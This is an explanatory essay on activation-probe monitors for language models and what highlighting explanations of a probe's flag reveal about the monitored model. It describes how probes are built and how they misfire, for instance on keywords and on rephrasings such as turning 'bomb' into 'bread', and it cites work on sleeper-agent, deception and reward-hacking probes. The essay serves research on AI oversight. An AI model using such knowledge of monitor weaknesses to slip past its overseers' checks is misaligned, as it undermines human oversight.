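# What explaining a monitor reveals, or hides, about the model it monitors

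## Monitors that read a model's activations, and what can be explained about them

An activation monitor is a small classifier that runs alongside a large language model and reads its activations, the numbers the model computes while it processes text. Developers train the monitor to recognize a property, such as a request for help with a cyberattack. When its score is high enough, it raises a flag, and the developer can then block the reply, send the conversation to a slower and more careful reviewer, or bring in a person. The monitor is usually a *probe*, which is often just a weighted sum of the activations followed by a cutoff. The language model it monitors is called the *base model*.

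Software can help reviewers see why a monitor flagged a passage by highlighting the words that contributed most to the monitor's score. Suppose the base model is writing a content-moderation summary, and the text so far reads *The harassment report included: "[slur]." The platform*. A toxicity monitor flags the passage. The software highlights the slur, and the base model then writes "removed".

In that example, the monitor raised a flag and the model produced the word "removed", which are separate events. The highlight is computed from the monitor's score, so it explains the flag. Whether it also explains why the model produced "removed" depends on parts of the base model that played no role in computing the highlight. A reviewer looking at a single highlighted transcript could easily assume that it does, and would see little reason to doubt it.

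### From text to a flag

A language model splits text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and turns each token into a vector, a long list of numbers. The vectors pass through a series of layers, each of which adjusts the vector at every token position, partly by using the vectors at earlier positions. By the middle layers, the vector at the latest token contains a lot of information about the whole text so far. These vectors are the model's *activations*. After the last layer, the model converts the vector at the last position into a probability for every possible next token and samples one. It then adds that token to the text and repeats the process.

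A linear probe takes the activation vector from one layer, multiplies each coordinate by a learned weight, adds up the results and a constant, and converts the total into a score between 0 and 1. *Constitutional Classifiers++* (Cunningham, Wei and colleagues, 2026) describes a probe of this kind that Anthropic built to catch attempts to extract weapons information from its models. The learned weights form a vector, so they define a *direction* in the space of activations, and the further an activation lies along that direction, the higher the score. The probe raises a flag when the score is above a chosen threshold.

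Training a probe takes labels, saved activations and a modest amount of computing. In *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini*, Kramár, Engels and colleagues (2026) describe how Google DeepMind trained probes to detect cyberattack requests. They collected prompts and labeled each one y = 1 for an attack or y = 0 for a harmless request. They ran every prompt through the base model and saved the activations at one layer near the middle. Then they adjusted the probe's weights, leaving the base model unchanged, to minimize the cross-entropy, −[y log p + (1 − y) log(1 − p)], a penalty that grows as the probe's score p moves away from the label. They set the threshold afterwards on separate prompts, treating false alarms as the worst kind of error because requests from attackers and from people defending their own systems look much alike.

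Production probes are usually a bit more elaborate. A simple probe averages its readings over all the tokens of a prompt, which dilutes a short attack buried in a long document, so Kramár and colleagues take the maximum over tokens or over short windows instead. Cunningham and colleagues smooth the readings over neighboring tokens so that one odd token can't trigger a flag. Alfano, Stein and colleagues (2026), in *Monitoring Activations for Real-Time Detection of Cyber Misuse*, use a small recurrent network with about 350,000 parameters, which retains information from earlier tokens. In one harmful request they show, the score climbs from near zero over 19 tokens, and the probe flags the request at the first token above the threshold. All of these probes still take in activations and output a score.

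To label training data for a probe, Alfano and colleagues at Reflection AI had a language model cut long agent transcripts into chunks and judge each chunk against a policy on cyber misuse. They got the activations for training by passing the recorded transcripts, including some written by other models, through their own model, Beam. For the transcripts from other models, the probe learned from Beam's activations on words that Beam didn't choose. This is a sensible way to build a detector of harmful text, but it trains the probe to predict how text is judged under a policy, and the training penalty doesn't depend on what Beam would write next.

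Developers accept the effort of building probes mainly because probes are cheap to run. Kramár and colleagues note that having a second language model read every conversation instead can double the cost if that model is as capable as the first. A probe reuses activations that the base model already computes. The researchers estimate that their best probes cost less than a ten-thousandth as much as language-model classifiers of similar accuracy. They got their lowest error rate by using the probe alone for clear cases and passing the uncertain 8% to a language model, although the error bars on that comparison are wide.

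Other measurements also show little slowdown from reading activations. On a 7-billion-parameter model, *From Probe Scores to Alarm Policies* (2026) reports that capturing one layer's activations added no measurable delay for a single request and 0.067% for a batch of eight. These figures exclude the probe itself. Alfano and colleagues found that output speed fell by 0.6% with 64 simultaneous users, though they ran the probe on its own GPU. Their probe caught 93.1% of harmful chunks, compared with 72.7% for a language model reading the text, when both were set to flag at most 5% of harmless validation transcripts. Anthropic's system screens all traffic with a probe and uses a larger combination of classifiers to check what the probe selects. The system uses about a fortieth as much computation as the company's earlier single large classifier, and it flagged 0.05% of production traffic.

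Deployed systems use these monitors. Google has put misuse probes into the public versions of Gemini, and OpenAI added activation classifiers for cyber abuse to the safeguards on GPT-5.6. OpenAI's *How we detect frontier model misalignment* (2026) describes activation probes as "Layer 0" of the company's internal monitoring, beneath a model-based reviewer, an investigative agent and, eventually, human responders. Someone in that chain will read explanations of why a probe fired.

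### Where the monitor branches off

A little notation makes it clear what such an explanation can contain. Call the input text x, and cut the base model in two at the layer the probe reads. The lower layers turn the text into an activation, h(x). From there the computation forks. On one branch the monitor computes its score,

m(x) = σ(w·h(x) + c),

where w is the vector of learned weights, w·h(x) is the weighted sum, c is the constant and σ(z) = 1/(1 + e^(−z)) is the squashing function. On the other branch the upper layers, written g, carry on from the same activation and compute the model's output,

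y(x) = g(h(x)).

For the moderation report, y might be the margin by which the model favors "removed" over the next best word.

An *attribution* assigns each part of the input a number for how much it contributed to some chosen quantity. That quantity is the *target* of the explanation. One common way to get such numbers is to ask how fast the target changes when the input changes slightly, which is a derivative. The chain rule gives, for the two targets,

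∂m/∂x = m(1 − m) · w · ∂h/∂x

∂y/∂x = ∇g(h) · ∂h/∂x

Both lines contain ∂h/∂x, the response of the lower layers to the text. The factor m(1 − m) is a positive number that scales every word equally, so it doesn't affect how the words rank. The monitor's line has w where the model's has ∇g, the sensitivity of the upper layers to each coordinate of the activation. Because the monitor's line doesn't contain g, an engineer could replace the upper layers so that the model wrote nonsense or the opposite answer, and the highlights on this text wouldn't change.

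A method that deletes a word and recomputes m has the same limitation as one that uses derivatives, because computing m never requires running the upper layers. A better highlighting technique can explain m more accurately, but it still won't explain y. The two explanations will agree if w and ∇g happen to point the same way at this activation, as they may sometimes do. Training doesn't guarantee this, since developers fit w to labels and ∇g depends on what the base model learned in its own training.

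Some probes read several layers at once, so the cut has to go above the highest layer they read. If that layer is near the top, g shrinks to the last few steps, though the probe's weights and the model's own output weights are still different vectors with different origins. Also, x often includes words the base model wrote earlier in the conversation, which the upper layers helped produce. An attribution for m treats those words as given text, so it can highlight a dangerous command in the model's own reply without explaining why the model wrote it.

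With the fork in view, "why did this get flagged?" breaks up into three questions.

1. *Why did the probe give this activation a high score?* The weights w and the activation h(x) settle this between them, coordinate by coordinate. When a probe pools over many positions and layers, its score still splits into parts, and *Does Out-of-Sight Equal Out-of-Mind in CoT Monitorability?* (2026) uses such a split to find the positions and layers "most responsible for the probe's decision".
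2. *Why did the model's lower layers produce this activation?* Here the explanation has to go back through ∂h/∂x, to the words of the input or to the model's intermediate computations. *Tracing Relational Knowledge Recall in Large Language Models* (2026) does the former. Palit, Draye and colleagues (2026), in *How Do Linear Probes Emerge?*, do the latter, and put the question as "Which internal computations made this concept detectable in the model for this prompt?"
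3. *What did the upper layers do with it?* This one is about g.

An explanation of the monitor can show why the probe scored the activation as it did and why the lower layers produced that activation, but it doesn't cover what the upper layers did next. The lower layers belong to the base model, so the explanation does give some information about the model's computation. That information is limited, because an activation in a large model has thousands of coordinates and the explanation covers only how the text moved the activation along the one direction w.

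### An example with two coordinates

The moderation report can show how much the two accounts may differ. The numbers below are invented, and the sentence is modeled on one that Palit and colleagues use to motivate their experiments with toxicity probes on real models.

Suppose the activation has only two coordinates, a and b. Roughly, a tracks abusive language and b tracks whether the text is a report about abuse. Each phrase in the text adds something to both coordinates. The probe reads only a, but the model's next word depends only on b.

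| Phrase | Adds to a | Adds to b | Share of the probe's score | Share of the output's score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| the slur | 3.0 | 0.2 | 88% | 6% |
| "harassment report" | 0.3 | 2.5 | 9% | 71% |
| "platform" | 0.1 | 0.8 | 3% | 23% |
| Total | 3.4 | 3.5 | 100% | 100% |

(The shares are of the totals for a and b, before any constant or squashing.)

Suppose the probe has w = (1, 0), c = −2 and a threshold of 0.5. Its score is σ(3.4 − 2), about 0.80, so it raises a flag. Suppose also that the model's margin in favor of "removed" is b − 1.5, which equals 2.0 here, so the model writes "removed".

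Deleting the slur lowers the coordinate a to 0.4 and the probe's score to about 0.17, so the flag disappears, as a reader would expect from the highlight. But b only drops to 3.3, which leaves the margin at 1.8, and the model still writes "removed". Deleting "harassment report" instead lowers the probe's score to 0.75, which keeps the flag up, but the margin falls to −0.5 and the model writes a different word. A reviewer who took the highlighted slur as the reason for "removed" would have wrongly predicted the model's output after both deletions.

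The example is rigged, of course. I(t) could just as well have gone the other way.

Suppose the next word depended on a + b instead. The slur would then account for 3.2 of the output's score of 6.9, or 46%. If the next word depended on a alone, the slur's share would be 88%, and the explanation of the monitor would also explain the model. The probe's highlights are identical in all three cases, so a reviewer who sees 88% on the slur can't tell whether its share of the output's score is 6%, 46% or 88%.

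Real models are more complicated than this. Their layers are nonlinear, so the contributions of separate phrases don't simply add up, and a probe's direction rarely lines up with a single coordinate. These complications make both accounts harder to compute well, but they don't reduce the difference between them.

### Decodable information and used information

The same problem came up years before anyone used probes as monitors. In the 2010s, researchers in natural language processing trained probes to find out what a network's activations contained, such as parts of speech, verb tense and syntax. *Probing Classifiers* (Belinkov, 2021) reviewed that work and found a disconnect between the probe and the model's original task. Researchers train the model on that task, then train the probe separately on the model's activations, without involving the original task again. A successful probe shows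 that a property is *decodable*, meaning that a classifier can recover it from the activations, but not whether it is *causally used*, meaning that changing it inside the model would change what the model does.

Being able to decode a property from a model's activations is weak evidence that the model uses it. Belinkov cites studies in which probes recovered a significant amount of information from networks with random weights. He also describes an experiment in which Ravichander and colleagues built training data where every example had the same value of some linguistic property. The property was useless for the task, but probes could still decode it from the trained model. Elazar and colleagues tested use directly by removing properties such as parts of speech from a language model's activations and measuring how much worse the model got at predicting words. Removing a property that a probe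 could decode very well didn't necessarily make the predictions much worse.

Other evidence shows that a probe can find information the model uses. Giulianelli and colleagues had a probe for whether a verb should be singular or plural. When they used the probe's gradient to adjust a language model's activations, the model improved on sentences designed to test that agreement. Taken together, this literature shows that probes sometimes find information the model uses and sometimes don't, and that you can't tell which from a probe's accuracy.

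*Understanding AI from the Inside* (Barez, Wu and colleagues, 2026), a large survey of interpretability research for AI safety, makes much the same distinction. It notes that activations can contain information left over from earlier processing that no later layer uses. The survey accepts using probes to establish that information is present, or to sort cases early for closer study. Its list of improper uses includes concluding from a probe that the model uses the information, and judging a model's alignment by probing results.

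These problems don't stop a probe from working as an alarm. The survey's example is a *sleeper agent*, a model trained to behave normally until a trigger appears in the prompt. MacDiarmid and colleagues built a linear detector for one from pairs of prompts. In each pair, the model is asked the same question, such as whether it is doing something dangerous, and the answer is "yes" in one prompt and "no" in the other. The detector separated inputs with the trigger from inputs without it, with an AUROC above 0.99. (AUROC is the chance that a random positive example scores higher than a random negative one; guessing gives 0.5.) The detector only needed a direction that distinguished the two kinds of input, so it would have worked equally well if the model's bad behavior depended on a different part of the activation.

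Philosophers have a version of the distinction that doesn't depend on neural networks. *Representation in large language models* (Yetman, 2025) argues that an internal state of a system represents a feature of the world if four conditions hold: the state carries information about the feature, the system can exploit that information, exploiting it enables the system to behave robustly with respect to the feature, and the state plays a causal role in the mechanism behind that behavior.

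Information in this sense is *mutual information*, I(X, Y) = H(X) − H(X|Y), the amount by which learning Y reduces the average surprise, H, of observing X. It's a statistical relation that is easy to satisfy. Yetman gives the example of a map of Toronto. The map carries information about the city's streets, and someone who can navigate by it can exploit that information. Someone who can only use the map to soak up spilled milk can't, although the map carries just as much information. The map also carries information about the ink available at the factory where it was printed, which nobody uses to navigate.

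Belinkov notes that training a probe can be seen as estimating the mutual information between a model's activations and a property, which is Yetman's first condition. A successful probe shows that the information is there and that the probe can extract it. But the probe has weights of its own, so the model's upper layers may not be able to extract the same information, or may not use it even if they can. To find out, Yetman says, one has to alter the activations and see whether the model's behavior changes in a way that fits their supposed content.

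### Second-order explanations

An explanation of a monitor's output becomes a *second-order explanation* when someone offers it as information about the base model. For example, an engineer trying to reduce false alarms wants to know why the monitor fired on a harmless moderation report, and the highlighted slur is the right kind of answer to that question. An auditor who uses the same highlight to explain why the model wrote "removed" is relying on a second-order explanation.

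The evidence an auditor needs depends on the claim. An accurate attribution is enough to support the claim that the slur moved the model's activation along the probe's direction. To conclude that the slur shaped the reply, the auditor also needs evidence about g, such as an attribution whose target is the output, or an experiment that changes the activation along w and records what the model then writes.

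People move from one claim to the other with little notice, and the wording makes this easier. Researchers at Goodfire, a company that sells interpretability tools, built probes for *reward hacking*, where a model scores well on a task without doing what the task was meant to require. The title of their announcement, *Models know when they’re reward hacking* (2026), contains the inference from monitor to model, though the text puts "know" in quotation marks. The team found a direction in the activations by comparing averages over simple synthetic code examples. To check what the direction meant, they looked at which passages of internet text activated it most. One passage described computer makers who tune their processors to do well on speed tests, and another described a machine-learning system that cheated by hiding information it would need later.

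That is decent evidence that the direction responds to the idea of gaming a measure, and that the lower layers put something about the idea into the activation. But "know" usually implies more. People who know they are cheating can use that knowledge to hide the cheating or to stop. We can't tell from the passages whether the model can do anything similar, because they would be the same even if the upper layers ignored the direction completely.

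## What highlighted tokens show

A word is colored red in a flagged transcript because some procedure gave it a high score. Developers commonly use at least four such procedures, which compute different things and so can color the same sentence quite differently.

Let h_t be the activation at token position t, and let s(x) be the probe's raw score for the text x, before the squashing function turns it into a number between 0 and 1.

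| What the software colors | The number behind the color | The question it answers |
|---|---|---|
| Position scores | s_t = w·h_t + c | How high does the probe score the activation at this position? |
| Attention weights | α_t = exp(q·h_t) / Σ_j exp(q·h_j) | How much does this position count in the probe's average? |
| Attributions to input words | e_i · ∂s/∂e_i, or a refinement of it | How much of the score does this input word account for? |
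| Deletion effects | s(x) − s(x without word i) | How does the score change if this word is missing? |

As before, w and c are the probe's weights and constant. The vector q is a second set of learned weights that some probes have, and e_i is the *embedding* of word i, the vector the model looks up for the word before the first layer. All four explanations account for the probe's score.

### Scores and weights at each position

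Position scores take almost no extra compute, since many probes calculate them anyway. A mean probe averages them to get the score for the whole text, and a max probe takes the largest. If a mean probe is linear, the position scores average exactly to s(x), so the colors fully show the probe's arithmetic. With a max probe, only the highest-scoring position affects the flag, even though other positions are colored too.

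When the classifier isn't linear, token scores account for its output less exactly. *LLM Safety From Within* (2026) describes a small neural network that classifies a text from the average of its activations. To score each token for harmfulness, the developers skip the averaging and apply the same network to each position separately. But the average of a nonlinear network's outputs generally differs from its output on the average, so these token scores don't add up to the score that led to the text being flagged.

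An attention probe has two learned vectors, q and v. The vector q sets the weight α_t of each position, and v gives each position a value, v·h_t. The score is s(x) = Σ_t α_t (v·h_t), so a position needs both a large weight and a high value to raise it much. Coloring tokens by weight alone shows which positions have the most weight, but not whether they raised or lowered the score.

*Detecting High-Stakes Interactions with Activation Probes* (McKenzie, Pawar and colleagues, 2025) gives an example in which a probe's values and weights highlight different words. The value is high on "jammer", but the weights are largest on "research" and "purposes", which have low values. The probe classifies the message as low-stakes. A reviewer would see "jammer" in red if the software colored tokens by value, and "research" and "purposes" if it colored them by weight. Coloring each token by its weight times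 its value is better than using either alone. *Does Out-of-Sight Equal Out-of-Mind in CoT Monitorability?* uses this product, summing it over the positions in each layer and then combining the layers with another set of learned weights.

### Carrying the score back to the input words

The third family of methods starts from the score and works back through the lower layers to the embeddings. The simplest multiplies each word's embedding by the gradient (the derivative of the score with respect to that embedding) to get one number per word. A gradient only describes the effect of tiny changes, so if a word has already pushed the score up to a plateau, changing its embedding slightly barely changes the score, and the word gets a number near zero.

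*Integrated gradients* deal with this by starting from a baseline text x′, such as a row of blanks, with embeddings e′. The method moves gradually from the baseline embeddings to the real ones and adds up the gradients on the way:

IG_i = (e_i − e′_i) · ∫₀¹ ∂s/∂e_i (e′ + a(e − e′)) da

The results for all the words sum to s(x) − s(x′), the difference between the text's score and the baseline's. But most points along the path don't correspond to actual words, so the method relies on how the model behaves on inputs it never receives in practice.

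*Shapley values* come from game theory, where they divide a payoff among the players who earned it. Here the players are words. A word's Shapley value is the average change in the score when that word is added, taken over every order in which the words could be added one at a time to an empty text. These values also sum to the difference between the scores of the full text and the empty one. A text of n words has 2ⁿ subsets, so software estimates the average from a sample. It also has to choose what replaces an absent word, and that choice can change the values. The next section considers whether the values match the effects of changing the input.

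Deletion is easier to interpret. The software removes a word, runs the lower layers on the shortened text and recomputes the score. This shows whether the text would have been flagged without the word, which is what many reviewers want to know. It can still mislead. If a text contains two alarming words and either is enough for a flag, deleting one at a time never removes the flag, so both words look irrelevant. Deletion can also leave ungrammatical text that is unlike anything in the probe's training data.

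### A colored position and a responsible word

When highlighting is based on position scores or attention weights, a word can be red mainly because of the words before it. The model's attention layers copy information from earlier words into the activation at each position, and the probe scores the whole activation.

Suppose a probe scores each position of *Please disable the alarm.* and flags the sentence if the highest score is above 1. The invented numbers below split each score into a part from the token itself and parts copied from earlier words.

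| Token | From the token itself | Copied from "disable" | Copied from "alarm" | Position score | Highest score without this token |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Please | 0.1 | – | – | 0.1 | 2.2 |
| disable | 0.9 | – | – | 0.9 | 0.7 |
| the | 0.0 | 0.3 | – | 0.3 | 2.2 |
| alarm | 0.4 | 0.8 | – | 1.2 | 1.5 |
| full stop | 0.0 | 1.5 | 0.7 | 2.2 | 1.2 |

The full stop is the reddest token, though it adds nothing of its own. Deleting it lowers the highest score to 1.2, which doesn't remove the flag. Deleting "disable" lowers the highest score to 0.7 and removes the flag, although "disable" had only the third-highest position score. The colors are still misleading with a mean probe, where the full stop has 47% of the total score (2.2 out of 4.7) even though 74% of the total originates in "disable".

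Contributions in a real model don't separate this neatly, but position scores do depend on context. *Probing and Steering for Safety-Relevant Behaviours in Large Language Models* (Bajwa and Poesio, 2026) tested deception probes on 27 pairs of transcripts. Both transcripts in a pair had the same user question and assistant answer, but different system prompts (the instructions placed before the conversation), which made the answer honest in one and deceptive in the other. The probes scored only the positions in the answer, and a probe that averaged these scores separated honest from deceptive transcripts with an AUROC of 0.974. A classifier given only the words of the answer would have had an AUROC of exactly 0.5, because it would give both transcripts in a pair the same score.

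Similar evidence comes from models that write out reasoning before they answer. In *Do Thinking Tokens Help with Safety?*, Ri, Panigrahi and Arora (2026) trained probes on the activation at the first token of the reasoning to predict whether the model would refuse the request. Across four open-weight models, the AUROC was between 0.90 and 0.97 on harmful and harmless prompts combined. When they trained on the identity of that token instead, the AUROC was between 0.50 and 0.60.

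Ri and colleagues also trained separate probes at 20 positions along the prompt. Their predictions were weak over most of the prompt and improved sharply at the last few positions. A highlighter built from these probes would mostly highlight the end of the prompt, even if the objectionable words were in the middle.

Methods that trace the score back to the input, or that delete words and recompute the score, don't have this particular problem. They are slower, which may be why so many displays color positions instead.

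### The emergency exit

McKenzie and colleagues' work is a good test of what a highlight can establish, because their probes are strong and they looked for cases where the probes fail. The probes were meant to detect "high-stakes" conversations, where what the model says could have serious consequences. To create training data, the researchers had GPT-4o invent pairs of high-stakes and low-stakes situations, then write messages that people in those situations might send, in four languages and a range of tones and lengths. This produced about 8,000 examples.

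A probe could have learned just a list of alarming words. To reduce this risk, the researchers fitted a classifier based only on which words a message contains, and removed messages that relied too heavily on the most predictive words. They then trained probes on activations from layer 31 of 80 in Llama-3.3-70B.

The probes combined positions in one of six ways: the mean, the maximum, the last position, the highest average over any 40-token window, a softmax average that gives higher scores more weight, and an attention probe. The attention, softmax and mean probes worked best on six outside datasets, which included medical records, social media posts about mental health and conversations in which a model uses software tools. The attention probe had an average AUROC of 0.916. With the threshold set to allow 1% false alarms, it caught 43% of high-stakes cases, compared with 55% for the best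 language-model classifier. A classifier based on word statistics did much worse on the same datasets, so the probe was detecting more than vocabulary.

Still, the researchers fooled the probe with handwritten messages. In one, a user writes "I went to take my food delivery order via emergency exit doors" and asks whether this was very wrong. The probe classified the message as high-stakes, but switched to low-stakes when the researchers removed the word "emergency".

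This deletion test shows that, with the rest of the message unchanged, the word "emergency" determined whether the probe flagged it. It also shows that the word changed Llama's activations at layer 31 in a way that raised the probe's score.

But we don't learn how Llama interpreted the message. It may have replied with a safety warning or treated the message as a trivial question about manners. Comparing Llama's replies with and without the word would be a simple first step toward finding out.

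The researchers make a second-order inference of this kind themselves. They found that humor sometimes lowered the probe's score on high-stakes messages, and they suggest that the monitored model, Llama, may have misread the user's intent. They may be right, but we would also expect a low score if Llama understood the joke and the probe's direction didn't capture the seriousness behind it.

Bajwa and Poesio tested whether a high-stakes direction affects replies in a smaller model, Llama-3.1-8B. They trained new high-stakes probes on a sample of the same data, then *steered* the model by adding each probe's direction to its activations while it wrote its reply. They retrained the direction at each layer they steered and scaled it to equal the gap between the average low-stakes and high-stakes activations. A language model then rated, from 1 to 10, how seriously each reply treated the situation.

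On messages like those in the training data, the attention probe's direction raised the average rating only from 4.08 to 4.21. A simpler direction, the difference between the two average activations, raised it to 5.88. Yet the attention probe was the better detector on such messages, with an AUROC of 0.996 against 0.962. On real conversations from an Anthropic dataset, none of the three directions tested moved the rating by more than 0.4 points. The ratings are averages from an automated judge, so the small differences may be noise. Still, the results suggest that a direction can detect high stakes very well and have little effect on how the model replies.

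### Keywords, phrasing and word overlap

The false alarm over "emergency" is part of a wider pattern. In *False Sense of Security*, Wang, Wei and colleagues (2025) trained probes to separate malicious requests from harmless ones. The probes were over 98% accurate on held-out examples from the same datasets, but a naive Bayes classifier, which just counts words and short phrases, did nearly as well, mostly scoring above 95%. The probes also wrongly flagged 40–80% of harmless prompts that contained alarming words, such as "How to kill a Python process".

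The probes relied partly on phrasing, which word highlights are poorly suited to reveal. The researchers replaced the harmful content of malicious requests with something harmless but kept the grammar, so that "How to make a bomb" became "How to make a bread". The probes correctly classified only 8–37% of these new requests as harmless. When the researchers reworded the same harmless requests, accuracy rose to 83–100%. Someone testing the original request by deleting words might remove "bomb", find that the probe still flagged the request, and be unable to tell why, because no single word was responsible.

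It is less clear how far this generalizes. Wang and colleagues mainly used the last token's activation in the last layer, and their malicious and harmless examples came from different datasets with different styles, so the probes could easily have used style to tell them apart. McKenzie and colleagues wrote their examples in matched pairs and filtered out signal words, and their probe clearly beat word statistics. It still misfired on "emergency", which suggests that careful data reduces the problem but doesn't remove it.

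Probes that score a conversation as it unfolds have the added difficulty of deciding before the rest of the text arrives. In *Segment-Level Coherence for Robust Harmful Intent Probing in LLMs*, He, Sel and colleagues (2026) found that such probes often rely on a few high-scoring tokens, and raise false alarms when experts use sensitive chemical or biological terms legitimately. The smoothing in Anthropic's probe, which Cunningham and colleagues designed, didn't fully prevent this. The probe's training method gives the most weight to the highest-scoring stretches of text, so a few terms can still dominate.

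Their remedy is to require several stretches of text to support a flag together, and to penalize isolated spikes during training on harmless conversations. At a false-alarm rate of 1%, the new probe caught about 36% more harmful conversations than strong earlier probes. It still had trouble with text full of technical terms. On 448 harmless prompts that put alarming words into settings such as crossword clues and typo corrections, all the probes did worse than on the ordinary tests. So did a fine-tuned language model used as a classifier, which suggests the problem isn't specific to probes.

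A direct way to check for keyword reliance is to measure whether the highlighted tokens are the ones that word-counting would pick out. *Tracing Relational Knowledge Recall in Large Language Models* does this for probes that identify the relation between two entities, such as a bridge and the river it crosses. The model fills in blanks in a sentence, and the probe reads the outputs of its attention heads just before the second name appears. An attention head copies information from earlier positions, so the researchers can split each output into one part per source position. Multiplying each part by the probe's weights and adding up gives a token's attribution:

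TokenScore(j) = Σ_m ΔW_m · x_m(j)

Here x_m(j) is the part of the probe's m-th input that came from position j, and ΔW_m is the probe's weight for the predicted relation minus a weighted average of its weights for the other relations.

The probes chose among 16 relations after training on five examples of each. The researchers used these examples to score how characteristic each word was of each relation. For every test sentence, they ranked the words by this score and by attribution, and correlated the two rankings. Across four models with 1 to 8 billion parameters, the average correlation was close to zero, between 0.095 and 0.115. Only 5.3–7.7% of the probes' errors had attributions that closely followed the scores.

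The researchers conclude that word overlap isn't the main driver of these probes, and I think the evidence mostly supports them. But five examples give a noisy estimate of which words are characteristic, and noise lowers correlations. Nearly half of the positive attribution also fell on characteristic words. The method traces only the last copying step, so a seemingly uninformative token with a high score may carry information that an earlier layer moved there from a more informative one. The researchers say that the attributions explain the probe's decision, not the language model's computation.

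### Guardrails that never see the model's activations

Some monitors are separate text classifiers, often called guardrails. *A Lightweight Explainable Guardrail for Prompt Safety* (Islam and Surdeanu, 2026) describes one that labels a prompt safe or unsafe and marks the words that justify the label. It is a small language model, with between 22 and 304 million parameters, and it reads the prompt without access to the model it protects.

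They used another language model, GPT-4o-mini, to get example prompts with the right words marked. For each prompt, they asked it both why the prompt was safe and why it was unsafe, so one question always had a false premise. They used its answers only if it rejected the false premise and accepted the true one, and then kept the words that appeared in both answers.

The researchers masked the marked words and classified the prompts again to test whether those words mattered to the guardrail. In one version of the test, the guardrail's F1 score for unsafe prompts, which combines missed cases and false alarms on a scale up to 100, fell from 86.5 to 66.7 with one word masked and to 40.4 with three. This is evidence that the explanations are faithful, but it isn't overwhelming, because masking the key verb in a violent request can make the request harmless, so even a classifier with poor explanations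 might change its answer.

The researchers also report that their highlights matched the reference words much better than Shapley values or LIME, which fits a simple model to the classifier's outputs on altered copies of the text. On one dataset, the F1 scores were 79.6 for their highlights, 45.9 for Shapley values and 31.7 for LIME. However, the reference words came from the same procedure that produced the guardrail's training labels, so the comparison measures how well each method reproduces GPT-4o-mini's choice of words. A method could score badly and still describe its classifier accurately.

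Even perfect highlights from this guardrail would contain no information about the language model it protects. The guardrail shares no layers with that model, unlike a probe, which shares the lower ones. If a company replaced its language model with a different one, the guardrail would mark the same words in the same prompts.

Islam and Surdeanu argue for highlights because safety reviewers and auditors may have to check whether the reason for blocking a prompt fits the organization's policies or the law. The guardrail makes the decision to block, so explaining the guardrail is enough for that purpose.

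### Highlights as a debugging tool

Highlighting the tokens that a probe scores highly can quickly give developers ideas about what causes false alarms. One group of researchers plotted their probes' scores token by token to see where an older probe went wrong. It had flagged a novelist's request for believable names for fictional diseases, which the researchers attributed to terms such as "Neo-Ebola". Their new probe correctly didn't flag the request. Another plot showed a problem they had yet to solve: most of the probes wrongly flagged a player who wanted tips for a video game about spreading a disease.

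These plots need some care even when used for debugging. The researchers smoothed the scores, so each displayed value is a tenth of the current token's score plus nine tenths of the previous displayed value. A spike therefore fades slowly, and words just after an alarming one look worse than they are.

Bajwa and Poesio built an interface that lets a user type in a conversation and see each token colored by the probe's score. In their demonstration, a user asks whether quitting a job is a good idea, and the assistant agrees enthusiastically. The sycophancy probe's score is concentrated on the opening words, "Yes, of course". The probe may therefore be detecting agreement of any kind, which a developer could check by testing it on replies that open with the same words when the user is right.

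If the suspicion holds up, the developer can collect harmless examples that contain the misleading words, retrain the probe and run the tests again. None of this requires knowing why the base model wrote what it did. A small amount of data can be enough to improve a probe. In a summary of the high-stakes project, McKenzie, Pawar and colleagues report that adding 32 labeled examples from the setting where the probe would run raised the average AUROC from 0.91 to 0.94, and that adding 256 raised it above 0.97.

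## Importance scores for a decoder: brain imaging and a sentiment probe

Some explanations of a probe score each number the probe reads, instead of highlighting words, to try to show where in the model a concept is found. Long before anyone put probes on chatbots, neuroscientists who read mental states from brain recordings hoped to locate those states in the same way, and they worked out why this often fails.

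In brain imaging, a *decoder* is a classifier that uses readings from many channels, such as scalp electrodes, to predict what a person was doing, such as imagining moving their left or right hand. A linear decoder has one weight per channel. Researchers often drew these weights on a picture of the brain and took the large ones to mark the places involved in the task. Haufe, Meinecke and colleagues (2013), in *On the interpretation of weight vectors of linear models in multivariate neuroimaging*, called this interpretation a widespread misconception. Their simplest counterexample has two channels.

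### A channel with a large weight and no signal

Let s be the brain signal of interest and d a disturbance, such as the heartbeat. The first channel picks up both, and the second picks up only the disturbance:

x₁ = s + d

x₂ = d

Suppose channel 1 records x₁ = s + d and channel 2 records x₂ = d, where s is the signal and s and d are independent, with mean 0 and variance 1. A decoder with weights w = (1, −1) computes x₁ − x₂ = s, so it recovers the signal exactly. Its two weights are equally large, even though channel 2 contains no information about s. The decoder uses channel 2 to subtract d from channel 1. Statisticians call such a channel a *suppressor variable*, which improves a prediction without being related to the thing predicted.

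To find out where the signal appears, we can ask how strongly each channel varies together with the decoder's output, ŝ = w·x. Haufe and colleagues show that the answer comes from multiplying the weights by the covariance matrix of the channels, Σ:

a = Σw / Var(ŝ)

In the example, channel 1 has variance 2, channel 2 has variance 1, and their covariance is 1. So

Σw = [[2, 1], [1, 1]] · (1, −1) = (2 − 1, 1 − 1) = (1, 0)

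The output has variance 1, so a = (1, 0), which correctly shows that the signal is only in channel 1. The researchers call w the *filter*, because it extracts the signal from the channels, and a the *pattern*, because it describes how the signal appears in them.

A suppressor can even have the largest weight. In another of their examples, two experimental conditions differ only in channel 1, whose correlation with the condition is 0.83. Channel 2 is nearly useless by itself, with a correlation of 0.04. But the noise in the two channels tends to move in opposite directions, so adding channel 2 to channel 1 cancels part of the noise. The best linear decoder has weights proportional to (1, 2) and reaches a correlation of 0.92. Its pattern is again proportional to (1, 0). Someone who looked only at the largest weight would therefore pick the wrong channel.

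A filter has to both amplify the signal and cancel the noise, and a single weight doesn't show which of these it is for. The filter and the pattern would have the same shape if the channels were uncorrelated and equally variable, but Haufe and colleagues say that channels in real brain recordings are hardly ever uncorrelated.

They also simulated 64 channels in which the signal made up 10% of the data, a strong disturbance 60% and other noise 30%. Across 100 simulated datasets, the patterns had a correlation of 0.96 to 0.99 with the true map of the signal, compared with only 0.44 to 0.76 for the filters, depending on how the training penalized large weights. The filters also had large weights in a corner of the grid that contained only the disturbance. These weights were stable across datasets, so repeating the experiment wouldn't have exposed the mistake.

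### The surgeon and the brain–computer interface

Haufe and colleagues contrast a surgeon and an engineer, either of whom might want a map of a decoder. The surgeon has to know which tissue supports a function before cutting near it. The engineer is building a brain–computer interface, which lets a paralyzed person communicate through brain activity, and mainly wants accurate predictions.

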